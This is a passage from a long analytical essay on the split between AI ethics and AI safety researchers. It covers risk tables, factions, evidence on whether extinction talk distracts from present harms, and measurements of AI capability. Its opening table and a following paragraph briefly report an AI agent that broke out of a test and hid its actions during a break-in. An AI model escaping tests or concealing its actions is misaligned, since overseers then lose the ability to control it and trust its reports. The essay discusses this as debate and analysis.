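| Biased hiring tool | Now | Limited | Well documented | Many people unfairly lose jobs | Seller and employer | AI ethics |
| Product sold on false claims | Now | Less than advertised | Well documented | Wasted money, or deaths if a hospital relies on it | Seller | AI ethics |
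| Autonomous weapon | Now and later | Strong at one task | Wrongful deaths likely, mass killing uncertain | Mass killing | Armed forces, with errors by the machine | Neither |
| AI agent that breaks out of a test | Now | High at hacking, uneven elsewhere | It has happened | A break-in now, perhaps far worse with a stronger model | Developer, and steps the agent chose | Neither |
| Ruler who seizes power with superhuman AI | Future | Superhuman | Speculative | Permanent tyranny | The ruler, with an obedient machine | Neither |

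Prunkl and Whittlestone's survey of the literature lists autonomous weapons as a near-term issue. Hinton counts them as misuse by bad actors, although a lawful army may use them too. Turner, who works on AI safety, left Google DeepMind over them. A ban would satisfy people in both camps, but they might want it for different reasons. One person may fear that a weapon will misidentify a civilian, and another that the weapons will work perfectly for whoever owns the most.

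Gebru's and Hinton's accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face are compatible, since careless testers can let out an agent that hides its actions. In 2020 people could treat "present" and "not very capable" as nearly the same, because no available system could have carried out the break-in. Now a highly capable system can cause harm that is recent and documented.

The ruler fits the two profiles worst. The ruler controls the AI completely, so people have not lost control of it in the usual sense. Research that makes AI more obedient would help the ruler unless somebody also limited who may give the orders. Those limits depend on courts, elections and soldiers who can refuse, which are closer to the concerns of AI ethics. But somebody who regards superhuman AI as a sales pitch has little reason to prepare for this case. Taking it seriously requires accepting both AI safety researchers' claims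 about machines and AI ethics researchers' claims about power.

Even two cases that fit the same profile may need different checks. A fairness audit could expose the biased hiring tool, but a useless tool might pass the audit because it is equally wrong about everyone.

The answers tend to go together, as Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge. The hiring tool and Bostrom's paperclip machine differ on every question in the table, and the two camps are a convenient shorthand for cases like these. The shorthand works poorly for mixed cases, which are becoming more common as capable systems come into use.

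### Judging a risk and arguing about its politics

Disagreements about AI may be about how large a risk is or about who gains from discussing it. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, distinguish evaluating a risk from the politics of risk. They call the split into two camps "arbitrary and unnecessary", partly because it hides that opponents may be discussing different things.

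They recommend evaluating risks on a grid of likelihood against impact, a tool many companies already use. They tentatively rate human extinction by runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They consider environmental harm from data centres highly likely, but of medium or low impact compared with an industry such as construction. They stress that proper analysis could change any of these ratings. Because the grid can include all these risks, people can use it without first choosing a camp.

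Recognising a risk does not commit anyone to acting on it. Risk managers can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it or terminate the activity that causes it. A company could therefore acknowledge that extinction is possible and tolerate the risk for now, whereas the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have temporarily terminated the activity. In Sætra and Danaher's analogy, one executive at a chemical company worries about spills and another worries about whether a business with high carbon emissions can survive, but well-trained managers would plan for both.

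But those two executives share a chief executive who can settle their budget, and nobody has such authority over Gebru and Yudkowsky. The grid also can't resolve the main disagreement, which is over where extinction belongs on it. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is not a low likelihood for such an outcome. Still, the grid would show whether two people disagree about likelihood, impact or the right response.

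Some objections are political, and no risk estimate could answer them. Some critics think that measuring risks is itself political, because choosing which risks to measure favours some people's interests over others'. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the 2023 extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Emily Bender said that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would agree to fill in a grid with their opponents, but see a slim chance of a truce on issues such as audits and military AI.

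A regulator could believe both Bryson and Hinton, and so prepare for the danger while refusing to let the companies write the rules. Dividing the debate into two camps makes this position look inconsistent, because it treats distrust of the companies as a reason to reject their warnings.

### The "false binary"

Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype of each camp and reject both. The stereotypical AI ethics researcher thinks AI's problems are social in origin, dismisses recent excitement as hype and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical AI safety researcher thinks the problems are technical, believes the hype and sees the future as partly determined by economics and rivalry between countries.

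Bristow and colleagues do think the communities differ. In their view, one of the deepest differences is that AI safety researchers generally expect AI agents that nobody can control to become possible eventually, while AI ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The communities also have different values. AI safety research mainly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics research gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged. Their expectations of developers differ too, in an odd way. AI ethics researchers believe developers can do something about the problems they study, even though they see those problems as social and so harder to solve than technical ones. AI safety researchers think developers have the power to work on the problems that concern them, but doubt that developers can solve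 them.

The evidence against dividing people into two camps is that their other opinions do not divide along the same line. They disagree over whether intelligence can be quantified, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and whether open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter, will pose a significant risk. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, holds a combination of views that fits neither stereotype. The political left and right each include people who fear uncontrollable AI and people who do not. Members of both camps believe that technology companies usually neglect their responsibilities, and they worry that design flaws will be harder to reverse later.

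These examples show that there are exceptions, but not how many. Bristow and colleagues relied heavily on news articles, blogs and social media, and they acknowledge that opinions on the disputed issues may correlate with the divide. If nine in ten researchers fit the stereotype on every issue, two camps would still be a good summary. A survey could measure how closely the opinions go together.

Bristow and colleagues also reject the binary for a practical reason. Political scientists regard sorting people into mutually exclusive groups as a risk factor for destructive conflict. It makes stereotyping easier and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who openly agree with an opponent or criticise an ally. Without them, everyone in a group may privately doubt its line and believe that nobody else does. Bristow and colleagues fear that AI could become the subject of a culture war, and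 cite climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic as examples of how division can weaken the response to a shared problem.

They therefore urge people to become surprising validators. For example, an AI safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss algorithmic discrimination, and an AI ethics researcher might admit that some impressive claims about AI are true. They also recommend broad collaborations, public assemblies that keep any one community from deciding alone, and institutions with separate departments for separate concerns. Where evidence could settle a dispute, such as whether current AI makes bioterrorism easier, they want the two sides to design tests together.

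Joint tests seem the most promising of these proposals, because the camps' disagreement over uncontrollable agents is about facts. But Bristow and colleagues are too optimistic to expect progress in one field to count as progress in the other. More obedient AI is progress in AI safety, but it would make matters worse in the case of the ruler.

### More than two positions

Journalists and other observers have often counted more than two sides. Fortune (2023) described "at least three extremes": people trying to prevent doomsday, Meredith Whittaker's "firmly negative stance", and Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". Andreessen, who wanted less regulation, warned that the rules others were calling for could create a cartel of approved AI companies. Critics in AI ethics want stronger regulation, but they also accuse the industry of seeking rules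 that protect it from competition, so a complaint about regulatory capture isn't enough to tell which side someone is on.

That autumn, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders divided the debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. They identify the factions partly by vocabulary (*AI Risks*, 2023). Doomsayers talk about safety and reformers about ethics or integrity. Warriors talk about national security and economic competition, and fear either that terrorists will obtain powerful AI or that the United States will lose an arms race to China. Schneier and Sanders think some warriors are sincere and others want government contracts or protection from regulation.

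Including the warriors is useful because they have a large influence on policy and their main worry is neither bias nor runaway machines. But the three factions overlap. Schneier and Sanders discuss Sam Altman among the warriors because he sought rules against criminals and terrorists, but he had signed the extinction statement a few months earlier. They list "killer robots" among the reformers' worries, but a warrior might see them as weapons the country needs. Schneier and Sanders are also not neutral. They agree with the reformers about present harms and call the doomsayers' emphasis "a misguided bet with our future". Their remedies include an AI system developed under public direction to compete with the companies' products.

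By September 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR was describing the argument over AI as "not a clash between two opposing sides". Its guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), pictures six people: Gebru, Hinton, Amodei, the White House adviser David Sacks, the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon, and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Gebru belongs to the AI ethics camp. Hinton and Amodei both fear superhuman AI, but only Amodei runs a company trying to build it. Sacks and Bannon fit neither camp and oppose each other, since Sacks wants companies to build faster with less regulation and Bannon distrusts those companies.

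A list of factions can always grow, so some writers prefer to classify people by their answers to a few questions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations.

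| | Sees few obstacles | Takes obstacles seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects AI to transform society** | Superintelligence will overwhelm existing institutions | Institutions will set the pace, and many need reform |
| **Doubts or plays down transformation** | No position described | Existing institutions should stay as they are, and technology must fit them |

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves at the top right, which they consider neglected. They illustrate the difference with medicine. Many people at the top left expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic at the bottom right replies that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but ask whether better computer simulation or regulatory reform could shorten them. They object to people who defend the status quo for its own sake, for instance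 by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Narayanan and Kapoor had introduced the underlying idea a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society, and they criticise both utopian and dystopian writers for treating it as a separate species with plans of its own. Some readers misunderstood the word, so *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

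Their chart shows an agreement that the division into two camps hides. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics expect superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing AI itself. Yudkowsky would presumably fall in the same box as executives whose work he wants to stop. This grouping fairly reflects what they expect from the technology, but someone drafting a law would care more about their opposing goals.

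Institutions also slow some effects more than others. A hospital has to wait for trials before it adopts a new drug, but neither a criminal with a hacking tool nor an agent that has escaped from a test needs anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues answer this partly by calling for resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when somebody misuses a capable model or a model misbehaves. They consider it the most neglected protection. The success of resilience also depends on speed, because people must strengthen those defences before they need them.

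### Camps as alliances

Someone might accept all this and still find the two camps useful. Members of a political party disagree about a great deal, but knowing a politician's party still helps to predict how they will vote. Similarly, "AI ethics" and "AI safety" might describe who works with whom, even if they describe opinions badly.

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* gives this reply some support. It counts a group as a tribe only if its members share beliefs, a sense of fellowship and some common infrastructure, such as events, forums or funding. AI safety and AI ethics both qualify. "AI as normal technology" did not qualify when Justen wrote, despite its influence, because nobody was holding conferences or lobbying for it. It has since gained some infrastructure in STABL, a new non-profit research organisation that Kapoor and colleagues announced along with their missing quadrant.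 Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving funds.

Justen also says that "China hawks" are not a tribe, because nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China and people use that aim to defend opposite policies. Supporters of AI safety say that regulation would build trust and speed up adoption, while their opponents say that companies would win the race if left alone. By this standard, Schneier and Sanders's warriors are less an alliance than a group of people who use the same language.

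The two original camps are real as social groups, since most researchers collaborate within their own community. Someone who knows a researcher's camp can often guess which conferences they attend and who funds their work.

The camps are a less reliable guide to what people believe, partly because their concerns have changed. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the AI safety movement grew and took up job losses, child safety and the concentration of power. Justen thinks many of its members now complain, as someone in AI ethics might, that AI companies are gaining enormous power without taking responsibility for the harm they impose on others. AI ethics has meanwhile merged into a wider left-leaning coalition that also objects to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Justen finds that this coalition tends to dislike AI products more than people who think AI may end the world do.

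AI safety is also divided over Anthropic, so a person's membership in that camp doesn't show whether they want the company to succeed or shut down. Some members, especially those close to Yudkowsky, call the company hypocritical for advancing a technology it describes as dangerous. Others, especially around Coefficient Giving, hope that a cautious company at the front of the field can set standards and warn governments. Financial and family ties complicate the disagreement. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, was a major early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, is married to an Anthropic co-founder and joined the company in 2025.

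Legislation is a harder test of whether the camps describe alliances. In July 2025, Sacks and his allies tried to pass a moratorium that would have punished American states for regulating AI. Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. When supporters tried again that November through a defence bill, more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters opposing the attempt. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

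AI ethics and AI safety researchers both distrust unregulated AI, so the division between them did not match the division over the moratorium. Bannon and Warren could both oppose it without agreeing about superintelligence, or even having an opinion on it. Whether senators trusted the technology companies would have been a better predictor of their votes than which danger from AI worried them most.

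## Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis combines four claims. Talk of extinction may lead the public to worry less about present harms, journalists to report on them less, donors and governments to fund less work on them, and lawmakers to give them less time. Each claim needs its own evidence because one could be true without the others. For example, voters could keep worrying about biased hiring tools while a legislature devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction risk.

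All four claims are about a change, so a gap between the two concerns does not prove them. Work on extinction could receive five times as much money as work on discrimination without having taken any from it. Talk of extinction is a distraction only if present harms get less attention or money than they would have without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers have to run experiments or look at what happened after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement made the fear of extinction widely known.

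### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws the public's concern away from present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024: in February with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result later.

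One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated various harms. The first experiment asked about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed two things, so the second experiment asked separately about likelihood (whether the harm would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The third experiment used all three measures.

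In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, but about equally for impact. Human extinction would presumably matter more than misinformation, so the similar impact ratings suggest that many participants were not comparing the harms with one another as they rated them.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms. A negative effect would support the distraction hypothesis.

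| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
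| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all of them were false, three or four would pass that test by chance, so the adjusted values set a stricter standard.

Six of the seven effects are positive, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant. Reading about extinction may make AI in general seem more dangerous. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms, which is easily significant before adjustment but narrowly misses the threshold afterward. Critics would expect this fall, because a biased hiring tool may seem minor to someone who has just read about human extinction.

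The third experiment did not reproduce the fall, despite its larger sample, but it was not an exact repeat. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, while everyone in the third was American. Participants in the second also rated only one randomly chosen statement about each kind of harm, while those in the third rated them all. Either difference, or chance, might explain why the results diverged.

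Finding no consistent effect also does not show that there is none. The third experiment's estimate for impact and its unadjusted P value (0.45) imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. This makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely among Americans who read five headlines, but a small fall remains possible. To show that extinction headlines have no worrying effect, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a fall would be harmless, and then show that any true fall is smaller. Hoes and Gilardi state in their title that the narratives "do not distract", but in their results section they report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

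The experiments also differ from real life in ways that could hide an effect. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has heard warnings for years. The control group had probably heard them too, since the extinction statement was about a year old by then, and this would shrink any difference between the groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. But people who sign up for online studies may know more about AI than the general public does.

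On a rating scale, a participant can also give both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

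Internet searches are a rough check on how people behave outside experiments. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for critics such as Meredith Whittaker rose after the spring of 2023, while searches for Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender barely changed. The people who have pointed this out mostly work closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, so they have a stake in the answer. ChatGPT had also made people more curious about AI in general, which could have hidden a loss of interest in present harms. Once general interest in AI is taken into account, searches for copyright do seem to have been somewhat lower when extinction was in the news, although people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

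### What moves people to act

Talk of extinction is unlikely to draw concern away from present harms if it bores people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of which warnings about AI would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

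For each question, respondents saw four messages picked at random and marked the most and the least compelling. After 15 questions, a typical respondent had seen each message about three times, which is enough to rank the messages across the whole sample. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk was the lowest-scoring theme overall and the lowest or second-lowest for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

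The ranking is relative, so a message in last place might still persuade somebody who saw it alone. Three messages is also a small sample for a theme. One of the mental health messages, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60% of people say they worry about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Concern is similar across these issues, but people's online searches differ. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI Safety Summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had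 confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and do not predict lasting campaigns.

They also have a stake in the answer, because they want governments to prevent catastrophe and say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Yet they advise others who fear extinction to campaign on jobs and children first. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to independent audits, safety testing before release and liability rules, which regulators could later apply to more dangerous systems.

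If campaigners took this advice, fear of extinction would bring money and staff to work on present harms. Critics might not welcome the help, because a campaign that uses bereaved parents to build support for controls on superintelligence may lose interest in the parents once the controls are in place. Trippenbach and colleagues fear the opposite failure, in which lawmakers impose an age limit on chatbots and consider the matter closed.

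### Press coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, give some idea of how much newspapers wrote about extinction. They collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the harms each article described. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

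| Kind of risk | Share of articles that mention it |
|---|---|
| Societal (lost jobs, deception, election interference) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, violent content) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one article can mention several risks. Discrimination appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), and European outlets mentioned it more often than the world average. A follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), again found that coverage varied by country for nearly every kind of risk, so critics in London and Nairobi may be responding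 to different coverage.

These figures make it hard to argue that extinction dominated the news. They don't show whether talk of extinction displaced coverage of other harms, because Allaham and colleagues report a single average for nearly three years. Coverage of discrimination could have dipped in May 2023 and recovered by the autumn without changing that average much. Counting articles also gives a front-page warning from Geoffrey Hinton the same weight as a paragraph about privacy on page 30.

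The researchers also checked GPT-4o's sorting against 1,060 summaries of harms that two of them had labelled by hand, and found that it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links kept them from retrieving nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted, so their sample might be missing much of the most prominent reporting.

Newspapers mentioned environmental harm only about a quarter as often as existential risk, which gives some support to Gebru's complaint that water use is neglected. But they mentioned lost jobs and other economic harms far more often than either, so if any topic drew attention away from the environment, economic harm is more likely than extinction to have done so.

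### Research money

The difference in funding is much larger than the difference in coverage, and it is growing. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, based on the sum of the figures listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026.

The second total is too high because some funders pass money to others on the list, which counts it twice, and because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. The ten foundations' Humanity AI pledge averages $100 million a year. The AI safety funders would still expect to give more than ten times that even if half of Coefficient's billion went to those other risks. The comparison leaves out what the ten foundations and others give outside the pledge.

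Not all of the money on the list is for preventing extinction, either. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million in 2026 through a programme that includes AI's impact on young people as well as the safety of models. The foundation had not published a list of recipients by November.

To show distraction, however, one would need evidence that funders moved money away from work on present harms, and the grants on record mostly increased. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and Humanity AI pledged $500 million two years later. Grants can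 take months to arrange, so those of August 2023 may have been decided before the extinction statement, but the later pledges came well after it.

These grants might have been even larger if extinction had not been in the news. But AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient supports. If it lost interest in AI catastrophes, its money might well go to malaria nets rather than audits of hiring software.

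Companies are a more plausible case of diversion, since a firm's safety and ethics teams draw on the same budget. In 2023, Lazar and Nelson noted reported cuts to teams working on present harms at a time of heavy spending on safety research, which is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. But technology companies were also laying off many other kinds of staff, and managers may dislike an ethics team that delays a product launch, whether or not they think about extinction. Researchers would need the companies' internal budgets to tell these explanations apart.

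Government money is harder to sort by concern. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with contributions from companies and foundations. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer universities about $1.5 million per project to study how to interpret and control AI. According to Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants*, a guide for applicants, the American standards agency NIST committed $20 million in late 2025 to two centres, one for AI in manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. Some of this research could serve both concerns, so assigning these sums to one of them would be a guess.

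### Lawmakers' time

Two events in autumn 2023 give opposing evidence. In October President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) Days later, Britain held its AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

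The executive order impressed Arvind Narayanan, who had once believed the distraction argument. He has since said that he was wrong about both public opinion and the groups that lobby for policy. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts since the order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

American states have passed far more laws about present harms than about catastrophe. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* counts 68 new laws on deepfakes, most of them about sexual images. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found that 2.9% of bills concerned the most advanced models, 5.4% AI safety, 9.6% employment, and 11.7% automated or high-risk decisions.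 The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common subject, with 223 bills, was governments' own use of AI.

The pattern continued in 2026. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law against catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Engine, which speaks for startups, counts close to 100 bills on chatbots in the same period. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that 14 states had passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Trippenbach and colleagues would have predicted this after the reports of teenage suicides. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that states were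 also moving from broad AI laws to separate bills for particular harms.

Bill counts are a poor measure of how legislators spend their time, because one disputed bill on advanced models can occupy a committee for longer than ten deepfake bills that everybody supports. The counts also don't show what legislators would have done without the talk of extinction. But if extinction had taken over their agenda, they would probably not have passed so many laws about other things.

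Some present harms do get little attention from American policymakers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify about 1,000 laws, proposals and other documents, most of them from the federal government. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a document had to refer to a risk clearly and specifically in at least several sentences to count as covering it well. The documents most often covered security flaws, governance failures, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency. Environmental harm, concentration of power and the devaluing of human work and culture were among the five risks they covered least.

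Many critics in AI ethics care about those three neglected subjects. But the best-covered subjects are ordinary regulatory ones, not extinction. The initiative suggests that officials may favour risks for which they already have laws and technical methods. It also warns that the language model tended to count general talk of governance as coverage.

Congressional hearings are a more direct record of what lawmakers spend their time on. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. Leach agrees with the critics that the hearings obscured present harms, but does not see talk of extinction as the main cause. Leach found that industry witnesses repeated three ideas, which senators took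 up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

Sam Altman told the senators that future AI systems might help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current ones could not. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. He also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

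Leach looked for ideas that rest on faith in technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, so the analysis was more likely to pick up promises than fears. Even so, it suggests that optimism about AI could instead explain the neglect of present harms. A senator who expects AI to cure cancer has a reason to put up with biased software and polluting data centres, whether or not anyone has mentioned extinction.

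## Are claims about AI capability inflated?

The promise that AI will cure cancer and the warning that it may end humanity both assume that AI is extremely capable, or soon will be. If AI systems are weak and will stay weak, both claims look like advertising, as Gebru and Bender argue, and regulators can concentrate on the people who sell and use faulty products. If they are strong, concerns about human misuse and concerns about superhuman AI begin to apply to the same systems. A model that can break into another company's network is dangerous when a criminal has it, when its maker tests it carelessly and perhaps, once it is capable enough, when nobody is directing it.

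People who call AI overhyped may mean that companies exaggerate what their products do, that even the best existing systems are weak, or that AI will not surpass people at most tasks. Someone can believe one of these claims and reject the others. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, have spent years exposing bad AI products, but they also expect AI to transform society. They renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, in 2025 when they turned from AI's present effects to its medium-term future.

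### What the best systems can do

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence, because people can check a proof without trusting the company that built the system. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer program verified every logical step. In November, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which a computer can also check. That problem, about the limits of efficient computation, had been open since the late 1970s.

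A company could still exaggerate how much its AI did on its own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. But Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI for the related proof they released in November, so the dispute is more about credit than about what AI can do.

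The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's newest public model and 17.9% to 21.3% for the other models compared.

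The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Some of the increase came from better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a project in steps. Whether the model or the scaffolding improved matters to someone studying the models, but not to a client who wants a finished product.

The index counts work even slightly worse than the professional's as a failure, so an agent that fails may still have saved somebody a day. But a client who replaced freelancers with the best agent would get worse work nearly six times out of ten, and would need enough expertise to notice. The index also leaves out jobs that nobody can do remotely, such as nursing.

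Another widely cited measure comes from METR, the evaluator whose independence Gebru doubts. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, many of them in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that this "time horizon" rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026.

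A 12-hour horizon means that the model fails about half of the tasks in the set that take a person 12 hours. People often misread it as meaning that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in that time. For work in which failure has serious consequences, the horizon at 80% reliability is more useful, and that had reached only about three hours by April 2026. Even so, a system that succeeds at most three-hour programming tasks is not weak, and neither is one that solves problems mathematicians had worked on for decades. It was reasonable to call many chatbots weak in 2022, but as a general statement about present systems, the claim is false.

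### Where the same systems fail

Companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check each attempt, as it can in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose promising research questions, because it may take a year to find out whether a choice was good.

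METR added some tasks of this kind to its measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the progress is also becoming more difficult to measure. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's staff scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

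The research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could make a discovery from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips, cut them off from the internet and asked them to invent a better way of training AI models. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

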